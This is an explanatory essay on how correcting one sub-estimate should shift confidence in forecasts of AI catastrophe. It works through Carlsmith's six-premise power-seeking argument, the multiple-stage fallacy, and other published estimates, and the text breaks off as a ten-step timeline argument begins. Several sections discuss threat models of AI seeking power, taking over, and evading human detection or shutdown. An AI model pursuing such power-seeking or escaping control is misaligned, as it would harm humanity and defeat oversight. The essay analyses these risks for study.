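# How much one discovered error should change confidence in an AI risk argument

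## How an error in one step reaches the conclusion

Arguments about when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive, and how dangerous it will be, usually combine several estimates. A forecast of arrival may multiply the growth of computing budgets by the growth in chip performance. An argument about danger may combine the probability that a powerful system acquires harmful goals with the probability that its makers would then miss the problem. Each number or probability used in such an argument is a sub-estimate. Critics regularly find that one of them is wrong. Correcting it sometimes barely changes the conclusion, but it can also shift a forecast by years or remove all the support the argument gave its conclusion. A few rules of elementary probability explain the difference.

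A small example comes from philosophy. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could escape destruction by extremely powerful AI. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If such systems do appear, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the ones with destructive goals. Destruction requires all four safeguards to fail, so the three philosophers multiply four probabilities of failure, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. With a 50% chance of failure at every stage, the result is 6.25%. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". ("Destruction" here covers near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as outright extinction.)

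The paper contains an arithmetic error. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each of four safeguards a 5% to 25% chance of success, and they report a probability of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper figure is right, but the lower one should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power; 24% is 0.75 to the fifth power. The correction raises the lower end of the range by about eight percentage points. It does not affect the claim of "at least 5%", because the argument for that claim does not use the range.

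A mistake elsewhere in the same argument would matter more. Suppose the 50% chance that scientific barriers hold was based on bad evidence, and the correct figure is 10%. The probability of destruction then rises from 6.25% to 11.25%. If somebody proved that the barriers will hold permanently, the probability would drop to zero.

### Belief with and without the premise

Write C for the conclusion and A for one premise. The conditional probability P(C|A) is the probability of C on the assumption that A is true. Since A is either true or false, there are two ways for C to be true, and they exclude each other: C together with A, and C without A. Their probabilities therefore add up:

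P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(C and A) equals P(C|A) × P(A), and the other term splits up in the same way. This gives the formula of total probability:

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

When somebody shows that A is false, P(A) becomes zero, the first term vanishes, and the probability of C becomes P(C|not A). So a reader who learns that a premise is false should adopt the probability that the conclusion has in that case, which is seldom zero. For example, even if an argument about the danger of power-seeking AI fails completely, people could still cause a catastrophe by misusing AI that does not seek power.

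In a hypothetical case, let A be the claim that current training methods produce power-seeking systems, and C the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. A reader gives C a probability of 55% if A is true and 5% if A is false. She initially gives A a probability of 10%, which makes C 10% as well (0.55 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9). After reading about a set of experiments, she raises A to 70%, which raises C to 40%. How she should revise these estimates next depends on what she later learns about the experiments.

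| What the reader learns | P(A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| The experiments support A | 70% | 40% |
| A fault made the experiments worthless | 10% | 10% |
| Better experiments show that A is false | 0% | 5% |
| Better experiments show that A is true | 100% | 55% |

The fault in the experiments makes A an unsupported premise, which may still be true. The better experiments that go against A make it a refuted premise, which is false. People often confuse the two in debate. An opponent who exposes a bad experiment may claim that AI is safe, when he has only removed the reason for raising confidence from 10% to 40%. A defender may answer that the conclusion "could still be true" and keep her 40%, though she no longer has evidence for it. Returning to 10% assumes that the original 10% did not depend on the faulty experiments and that no other evidence has come in since.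 If other evidence has come in, the reader keeps whatever change in confidence it justified.

John Pollock drew a closely related distinction, which McGrath explains in *Undercutting Defeat*, between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A defeater is something that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the belief and its ground. If the ground is an experiment, its readings are still on file, but they no longer justify the belief.

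In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) also apply the formula of total probability, but they let A stand for the claim that a whole argument is sound. They study risk assessments that arrive at very small probabilities, such as those for disasters caused by particle colliders. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Even when a report calls a catastrophe impossible, some probability remains, because the report can only show that, if its reasoning holds, the catastrophe is impossible.

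The effect of a possible flaw depends on how extreme the original estimate is. Ord and colleagues note that for a risk of around 10%, the small chance of a flaw might change the estimate from 10% to 10.001%. Most published estimates of catastrophe from AI are well within the range where this correction is negligible, but some are not. In the most optimistic case that Cappelen and colleagues consider, every safeguard has a 90% chance of working, so the probability of destruction is one in 10,000. Someone who accepts those inputs but allows a 5% chance that they are wrong and the right figure is 6.25% should put the risk at about one in 310.

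Once somebody has found a fatal flaw, P(A) is zero at any level of risk, and everything turns on P(C|not A).

### Arguments that need every step

A conjunctive argument is one whose conclusion needs every listed step to hold. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the estimate for one step changes and the others stay the same, the product changes in the same proportion. For example, five steps at 80% each give a product of about 33%. Halving one of them to 40% halves the product to about 16%.

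Raising a step's probability can multiply the total by at most 1/pᵢ, because no probability can exceed 1. Proving one of the five 80% steps multiplies the total by 1.25, from 33% to 41%, but proving a step at 10% multiplies it by ten. A single underestimate can therefore badly distort an argument that uses several low probabilities to conclude that something is very unlikely, whereas confirming one step adds little when every step is already at 80% or 90%. Errors of equal size in percentage points can also have very unequal effects. Adding ten points to a step at 80% raises the total by an eighth, while adding ten points to a step at 10% doubles it.

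Several small errors in the same direction can change a conclusion as much as one large error. Lowering all five steps from 80% to 70% brings the total to 17%, almost the same as halving a single step. Cappelen and colleagues stress this compounding. Their pessimist gives each safeguard a 10% chance of working and their strong optimist gives each 90%, so their estimates differ by a factor of nine at each stage. Over four stages, the pessimist's probability of destruction is 66% and the optimist's is 0.01%, a factor of 6,561. (In another slip, the paper applies this factor to the chance of survival, which differs less than threefold, from 34% to 99.99%.) The same arithmetic can mislead an author who keeps dividing a conclusion into more steps and assigns each a modest probability, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

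If one step of a conjunctive argument is false, the product of the steps' probabilities is zero. The conclusion's probability is also zero only if the conclusion requires every step. *AI Survival Stories* meets this condition by definition, because a safeguard counts as working only if it saves humanity, so its success brings the probability of destruction by AI to zero. More often, the steps describe one of several courses of events that could lead to the same conclusion. The product is then the probability of that course, and the conclusion's probability is higher by whatever the unlisted courses contribute.

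Unlisted possibilities can also lower the risk estimate. Cappelen and colleagues mention a possible further category, "other survival stories". If such a safeguard had a 20% chance of working after the first four had failed, their 6.25% estimate would fall to exactly 5%, the threshold for what they call significant.

### Arguments with several routes

In a disjunctive argument the conclusion follows if any one of several routes holds. It is easiest to calculate the chance that they all fail. If route i succeeds with probability rᵢ and the routes are independent of one another, each fails with probability 1 − rᵢ, and so

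P = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If three independent routes to a conclusion each have a 20% chance of holding, the conclusion has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Removing one route entirely lowers this to 36%. The loss is 13 percentage points rather than 20 because another route sometimes holds in the cases where the removed one would have. Each route matters less when there are more of them. With six routes at 20%, the probability is 74%, and removing one lowers it only to 67%. By contrast, proof that any single route holds raises the probability to 100%.

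One such argument appears in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. The essay claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) with ability across science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It calls this claim disjunctive because many different advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, would each be enough alone. If a critic shows that speed counts for little, the claim keeps most of its probability, provided the other advantages are as good as the essay maintains. A critic may also object to the argument's structure, replying that no single advantage is enough and that an AI would need several at once. If that objection succeeds, it lowers the claim's probability far more, because the chances of the separate advantages must then be multiplied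 instead of added.

An argument can be conjunctive or disjunctive depending on which side states it. In *AI Survival Stories*, destruction requires all four safeguards to fail, so the argument for doom is conjunctive. Survival requires only one to succeed, so the argument for survival is disjunctive. Suppose each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, and scientists then establish that no technical barrier exists, which removes one safeguard. The probability of destruction doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%, while the probability of survival falls from about 94% to about 88%. Anyone who reports how far a correction moved "the result" should therefore say which probability they mean.

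Many real arguments mix the two structures. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what may follow once AI can perform every economically valuable task better than people can. They expect such systems to take over the main decisions in the economy and in government, and they allow for human extinction either immediately after this takeover or at some later date. In a simple version of that structure, let a be the probability that such AI arrives, b the probability of a takeover if it does, c the probability of immediate extinction after a takeover, and d the probability of later extinction if the immediate kind does not happen. The total is

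a × b × [c + (1 − c) × d]

An error does most harm in a step that every route to extinction depends on. With illustrative probabilities of 80%, 50%, 20% and 30%, the total probability of extinction is 17.6%. Ruling out immediate extinction lowers it only to 12%, because later extinction remains possible. Halving the probability of arrival lowers it further, to 8.8%, because both kinds of extinction depend on arrival.

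Such common points are easy to overlook when an author counts routes. If each of the three 20% routes in the earlier example consists of a shared premise with a probability of 50% and a separate step with a probability of 40%, the total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or 39% instead of 49%. Losing one of the separate steps reduces the total to 32%, but losing the shared premise reduces it to zero because all three routes depend on it. Routes that look different may still share a premise. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon argue that using different materials, assumptions or theories does not ensure that lines of evidence are probabilistically independent.

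### Chain and cable

The classic comparison of these structures to a chain and a cable comes from the American philosopher Charles Peirce's *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868). Peirce was objecting to Descartes, whose method took mathematical proof as its model and ran in a single line of inference, according to Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* (2020). Peirce wanted philosophers to copy the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of their arguments. He thought their reasoning should resemble a cable, whose fibres may each be very slender so long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected, rather than a chain, which is "no stronger than its weakest link".

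An argument in which any step may fail is weaker than its weakest step. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, pointed out that a real chain is exactly as strong as its weakest link, because once that link breaks, the others are no longer under tension and survive. If each of an argument's m steps has an independent probability p₀ of going wrong, the argument succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. Twenty steps that are each 95% reliable make an argument that is 36% reliable, even though no single step looks weak.

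Wimsatt gives the matching formula for a cable. If a result has m independent derivations and each fails with probability p₀, they all fail with probability p₀ᵐ, so the result is always more secure than the best of its derivations. This is the disjunctive rule again, applied to reasons for believing something instead of ways it might happen. The difference is that the result may still be true when every derivation fails, so 1 − p₀ᵐ is its minimum probability. For example, three independent derivations, each with a 20% chance of being sound, give a 49% chance that at least one is sound. If the result would have a 10% probability with no sound derivation, its total probability is 54%.

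Wimsatt also describes how failure spreads through connected claims. When an assumption fails, the results that depend on it lose their support, and then so do the results that depend on those. The failure stops spreading at the first claim with independent support, which loses one source of support but keeps the rest. Wimsatt calls a result "robust" when several independent methods agree on it. Robustness in this sense is a matter of degree, measured by how well a conclusion survives when someone replaces a premise or a method with a reasonable alternative. Agreement between methods can make a conclusion seem more robust than it is if the methods share a hidden assumption.

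### When a premise becomes less certain

Most discoveries about AI make a claim more or less likely without proving or refuting it. For example, after a replication fails or a benchmark turns out to be easier than it looked, a premise that seemed 80% likely might seem only 40% likely. Ordinary Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning from evidence, starts from a proposition that a person has become certain of, and in these cases there may not be one.

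Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents it through his example of a racehorse named Mudrunner, who does exceptionally well on muddy courses. A gambler looks up at a very cloudy sky. She does not become certain that the course will be muddy, but she thinks it more likely than before, and she raises her confidence in Mudrunner accordingly. Jeffrey's rule takes the formula of total probability, puts in the new probability of the premise, and keeps the old conditional probabilities:

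new P(C) = P(C|A) × new P(A) + P(C|not A) × new P(not A)

With invented figures, let the horse's chance of winning be 60% on mud and 10% on dry ground. If the gambler's probability of mud goes from 20% to 80%, her probability of a win goes from 20% to 50%. Subtracting the old equation from the new one puts the rule in a handier form:

change in P(C) = [P(C|A) − P(C|not A)] × change in P(A)

The bracket measures how much the conclusion depends on the premise. If C is about as likely without A as with it, the bracket is close to zero, and even a complete reversal on A barely changes confidence in C. In the table above, the bracket was 50 percentage points, so a 60-point fall in confidence in the premise lowered confidence in the conclusion by 30 points. The equivalent in forecasting models is sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes when one of its inputs changes.

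The rule requires that what the person has learned affect the conclusion only through A, so that P(C|A) and P(C|not A) stay the same. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* calls this requirement by its usual name, Rigidity, and notes that Jeffrey himself denied that it holds in general.

An example from Jonathan Weisberg, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how Jeffrey's rule can fail. Someone glances at a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. Before the glance, learning that the lighting was tricky would not have changed her opinion of the bean's colour. After the glance it should, because her opinion now rests on how the bean looked. But Jeffrey's rule, applied to the proposition that the bean is red, does not change the probability of tricky lighting given that the bean is red, or given that it is not. Those two probabilities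 were equal before the glance, because lighting and colour were independent, so they are still equal afterwards. The rule therefore implies, absurdly, that news about the lighting would still not change her confidence in the colour.

In an argument about AI, the equivalent of the lighting could be anything that several steps share, such as a dataset or one person's habit of judgement. Take the five steps at 80% again. Suppose a critic shows that one of them should be only 40%, and that the author overestimated it by relying on a survey with a biased sample. If no other step used the survey, P(C|A) is still 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the conclusion falls to 16% as before. If all the other steps used it and each should come down to 70%, P(C|A) is 24% and the conclusion falls to just under 10%. Someone who changed only the number the critic corrected would get 16% and miss the further fall.

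The knock-on effect can also make a correction smaller. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people could use AI accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. In their even case, every safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If a run of accidents showed that human oversight was much less reliable than people had hoped, with an 80% chance of failure, that change alone would raise the probability of destruction to 10%. But if the same accidents also raised the chance of an effective ban from 50% to 70%, the probability would be 6%, slightly lower than at the start.

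### Three questions to ask of an error

For any error in an argument of this sort, the rules above come down to three questions:

- How much does the conclusion depend on the step?
- What else supports the conclusion?
- What can a reader infer from the error about the remaining steps?

In a conjunctive argument, the conclusion's dependence on a step is the ratio of the new probability to the old. In general, it is the difference between P(C|A) and P(C|not A), where A is the step and C is the conclusion. A critic can often find it by rerunning the author's model with the corrected number, without having to judge whether the model is good.

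P(C|not A) reflects whatever other support the conclusion has. A reader usually has to look for that support outside the argument under discussion, because an author making one case has no reason to list the others. People with different background beliefs will assign different values to this term, so two readers can agree completely about an error and its effect on the argument and still disagree widely about the conclusion.

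Judging what an error implies about the remaining steps is the hardest part, because it depends on why the error happened. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations done with the model. They treat the correctness of the calculations as independent of whether the theory and the model are adequate. On that view, the multiplication error in *AI Survival Stories*, which gives 24% instead of 32%, is no evidence about the chance of a ban or of any other safeguard. It is some reason to check the paper's other multiplications, since there may be more errors, but the five totals in its table of estimates are correct. An error of substance would be a reason to check more of the argument. If the philosophers had overrated the scientific barriers because they underrated the pace of AI research, the same mistake could have made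 them too hopeful about a ban, which governments would have less time to agree on, and about oversight, which engineers would have less time to build.

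## Carlsmith's six-premise argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the case for worrying about advanced AI into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones hold.

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people.

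| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
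| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises.

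The product is the probability that all six premises hold. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that power-seeking AI causes without all six holding. For example, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even though there was no strong incentive to. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does not seek power. Even so, he writes that he would be "a *lot* less worried" about the next half-century if one of the premises turned out to be false, so for him P(C|not A) is low for every premise.

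### Correcting three of the premises

Suppose a reader in 2026 decides that the first premise is now certain. Replacing its 65% with 100% raises the overall probability from 5.1% to 7.9%. If she also treats the second premise as certain, the overall probability is 9.9%. These calculations only illustrate the rule and are not how Carlsmith reached his revised 2022 figure.

Much of the first premise has come true. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. This is good evidence of planning and, in some fields, of ability beyond the best humans. Strategic awareness is harder to establish. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote in 2026 that he did not think current language models were very strategic or aware of their situation, though he added that this was changing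 rapidly.

The second premise also looks stronger than it did in 2021, because AI companies now build and sell agents as products. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised systems, none of them an APS system, might do most of the work instead. That could still happen if a design that narrowly misses his definition proves more competitive. A cautious reader might therefore give each of the first two premises 95%, which makes the overall probability of catastrophe 8.9%.

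Suppose researchers then find unintended power-seeking easier to prevent than Carlsmith thought, and the third premise falls from 40% to 20%. With the first two premises certain, the total drops from 9.9% to 4.9%, slightly below the original estimate. A reader would think the risk had nearly doubled after hearing only about the first two premises, or halved after hearing only about the third.

All these calculations change the probability of one premise and leave the others alone, as Jeffrey's rule does, but it is doubtful that the others should stay fixed here. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress". If APS systems arrive around 2030, engineers will have had only about a decade, so their arrival would confirm the first premise and also be a reason to raise the third. Raising it to 60%, with the first two certain, gives a total of 14.8%.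 Timing matters even more to Nate Soares of MIRI, who puts the risk at 77% or more by 2070 in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* but told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence came after that date.

### Silver's forecast and the multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics object to the method itself, because they think that splitting an event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to produce an answer that is too low. On their view, correcting one premise at a time usually means adjusting an estimate that was too low to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, named this the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post, using an example from American politics.

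In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he listed six stages Trump would have to survive and explained that he got 2% by giving him a 50% chance at each (the exact figure is 1.6%). Trump then got through the first four. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two stages would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but by then prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky points out that 74% is roughly the result of combining a 90% chance of collecting the remaining delegates with an 80% chance of then winning the convention.

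Yudkowsky describes three mistakes people make when they reason this way. The first is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages having happened. Imagine a jar of sweets that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first ten sweets are all blue is one in three, because the first blue sweet settles the colour of the rest. Somebody who multiplied one third by itself ten times would get about one in 59,000. Similarly, a Trump who had won through March was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks people find this hard even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprising event changes their minds much less than seeing it happen.

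Another mistake is to treat a step as required when it is optional. Yudkowsky did not think this mistake mattered much in Silver's case, but it matters somewhat in Carlsmith's, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without strong incentives to build it. In a later discussion, Carlsmith said that he did not see such exceptions making up more than about half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total risk would be 10.3% instead of 5.1%.

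The last mistake comes from a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Suppose the right probability for some claim is 90%, and an author splits it into 24 sub-claims that must all be true. A reader who gives each of them 95% may think she is being generous, but the product is only 29%. To reach 90%, she would need to average 99.6%. An author who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding stages.

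*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as later writing that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six stages multiply to 10% to 15% if they average 68% to 73% each. By that standard, he had underestimated the typical stage by about 20 percentage points and the total by a factor of five or more.

Multiplying stages was probably only part of the problem. According to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), Silver thought most of the problem may have been that his early forecasts had no statistical model behind them. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model. Silver had also raised his estimate as the campaign went on, to 5% in September and 12% or 13% by early January.

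He also noted that the nomination was just one event. Trump's win favours a forecaster who had said 10% over one who had said 2%, but only by five to one. The case is a clear example of the fallacy, but it cannot show how often people commit it.

### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

Defenders of the method reply that the multiplication rule holds for any number of steps, however closely they depend on one another, as long as each probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier steps. Nothing in Yudkowsky's list contradicts this. Two of the mistakes he lists involve applying the rule to bad probabilities, and the other is confusing the probability of one route to the conclusion with the probability of the conclusion.

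A critic who alleges the fallacy therefore still has to find the bad number or the missing route. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics will work was Yudkowsky's worst example, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had deliberately left out alternative routes because he thought one route much likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method before anybody called it a fallacy.

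Carlsmith accepts that long arguments invite bias, but he points out that short ones do too. Compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many things have to happen. And the fact that one method may be biased does not show that another is better, since some conclusions really do depend on many steps. As a check, he restated his own argument with three premises:

- There is a 65% chance that APS systems become possible and affordable.
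- If they do, there is a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy.
- If both of these hold, there is a 20% chance that deployed systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The probabilities in the shorter version multiply to 4.6%, slightly lower than Carlsmith's first answer. If having more stages had pushed that answer down, the shorter version should have come out higher. This is a weak test because Carlsmith made both sets of estimates, and he says he had got used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

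Soares used the same three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this was still too low, partly because he might not have properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. His result is about 17 times Carlsmith's, but the number of stages cannot explain the gap, since both used three. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on the first premise, 2.7 on the second and almost 4.8 on the third, so most of the disagreement is about whether dangerous systems, once deployed, would take power from humanity.

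Some other people who assessed the report gave an overall probability as well as one for each premise, which provides a further check. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who was worried about the fallacy, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall probability was 65%. The company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. By May 2023 their median estimates were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, while their median for all six premises together was 1%.

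In both cases the direct estimate is higher than the product, as we would expect from the fallacy, but there are other possible explanations. Kokotajlo's overall figure may include catastrophes that the premises do not cover, and the median of group members' products need not equal the product of the group's median probabilities. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises higher probabilities than he did, and the last three much lower ones.

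The reluctance to give extreme numbers can also make a risk look too high, because whichever outcome an author breaks into steps will look unlikely. One of Soares's objections was that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If an author lists six conditions for survival and gives each a 50% chance, survival has a probability of 1.6% and catastrophe 98.4%. If the same author instead lists six conditions for catastrophe at 50% each, catastrophe has a probability of 1.6%.

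### Correlations between the reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review a draft of the report, among them Soares and Kokotajlo. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to Soares's 77% or more. Six premises make 15 pairs. For each pair, one can ask whether reviewers who gave a higher probability to one premise also tended to give a higher probability to the other. For 13 of the 15 pairs the correlation is positive. (This calculation uses the logarithms of the odds, leaves out one reviewer whose answers were incomplete, and divides Soares's combined estimates evenly among the premises they cover.)

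If the 15 correlations were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time. But they are not independent, because they all come from the same few people and each premise appears in five of them. The sample is also small, so the pattern is little more than suggestive.

The pattern does not show that the premises depend on each other or that reviewers who multiply their estimates get too low an answer, though some people take it as evidence of both. Suppose one reviewer gives every premise 90% and another gives every premise 10%. Their estimates are perfectly correlated, yet both reviewers may believe that the premises are independent. If all the reviewers gave identical figures, there would be no correlation between people, even if the premises depended strongly on each other.

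Carlsmith's numbers include an example of dependence between premises. He gives the third premise a 40% chance if there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and a 35% chance in the three-premise version, which does not assume such incentives. Since he puts the chance of strong incentives at 80%, the third premise would have only a 15% chance without them. This dependence does not bias his product, because he used the 40% figure, which already assumes strong incentives.

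The correlation between reviewers matters to a reader who does not know which of them to believe. Suppose one reviewer gives every premise 90%, the other gives every premise 10%, and the reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. She should put the probability of catastrophe at about 27%, the average of the first reviewer's 53% and the second's result of almost zero. If she instead averaged the reviewers to 50% on each premise and then multiplied, she would get 1.6%.

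The same calculation can be done with the real estimates from the nine reviewers who gave a number for all six premises. Averaging their estimates for each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's estimates first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%, twice as much.

The gap matters when the reader learns that a premise is true. Suppose she starts by trusting the nine reviewers equally and then becomes certain of the first two premises. She should now give more weight to the reviewers who thought those premises likely, who also tended to give the later premises high probabilities. Her estimate rises from 11% to 28%, whereas it would have risen only to 13% if she had worked from the averages. Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland account for almost three quarters of the combined 11.2%, so a reader who trusted them less would get a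 much lower figure.

### The five stages of Bentham's Bulldog

The argument over stages resumed in 2026 over the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He reached this figure by estimating the probability of each of five ways humanity might escape, assuming the others had failed.

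| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance of disaster so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to make them safe | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The reviewer has since corrected a factual error in the review. He had believed that an advanced model would always need a data centre to run, which would make it easier to stop. After learning that such models may soon run on a personal computer, he raised his estimate of the chance that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone from 70% to 80%. With his other estimates unchanged, this raises the total from 2.3% to 2.6%. Raising that estimate to 100% would have brought the total to only 3.2%.

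An error about alignment would have mattered more, because Carlsmith gives each of the two alignment stages only a 30% chance of failing. If ordinary training had a 70% chance of failing, the total probability would be 6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He thought Silver's forecast was different because if Trump passed the first three stages, he would probably pass them all, whereas misaligned AI might still be fixed or stopped. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply probabilities when an argument needs several things to be true.

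Harms replied that calling the probabilities "conditional" is not enough. His most specific complaint is about double counting. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about the third stage partly because engineers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But the estimate for that stage is conditional on ordinary training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, having failed. Whatever caused that failure might also make the more sophisticated methods fail. If their chance of success were 40% instead of 70%, the total would double to 5.2%.

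Harms also made a mistake when he read the review as relying on one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Another commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was probably using the name as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods. Harms accepted that this might undo much of his criticism of the second stage. The complaint about double counting still holds and may even be stronger, because if the second stage covers every ordinary method, its failure rules out more of what the third stage depends on.

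Harms used the multiplication rule to challenge the review's 60% estimate for the near miss. For this way out to work, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% probability, their combined probability is 33%. Using 33% in the fourth stage raises the total to 4.4%. Carlsmith warned about hidden conjunctions like this one, but here it made the argument too optimistic.

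Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People might use a superintelligence to commit some horrific act, or humanity might lose its power gradually through economic competition, with no moment of takeover. Bentham's Bulldog had not meant his 2.6% to cover all catastrophes involving AI. He had estimated some of these other routes separately, giving about 8% to extinction or permanent disempowerment that AI causes in other ways.

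Bentham's Bulldog acknowledged that several well-informed people put the risk far higher than he does, at between 10% and a third. He answered that an outsider would see considerable uncertainty about many of the steps and so would still reach a total near his. Harms thinks this is how the fallacy works, and he illustrates it with an example that exaggerates the danger. Someone who knows nothing specific about the year 2093 might find a 99% chance of surviving it reasonable. Applied to each of the next hundred years, that figure implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century.

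Harms would replace the five stages with two: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things turn out fine if someone does. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give a 90% chance that somebody builds it and a 2.9% chance of disaster if so. Harms considers anyone who puts the second figure below 5% either overconfident or uninformed. Merging the stages does not prove him right, because the 2.9% follows from the same estimates, but it gives readers a number they can judge directly. A reader who puts the chance of disaster at 10% if superintelligence is built cannot also accept all the estimates for the last four stages, and has to decide which of them is too optimistic.

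## A ten-step argument that transformative AI by 2043 is very unlikely

People also multiply probabilities to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. In 2023, an Open Philanthropy essay contest asked, among other things, how likely somebody was to develop AGI by January 1, 2043. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated the probability at 0.4%.

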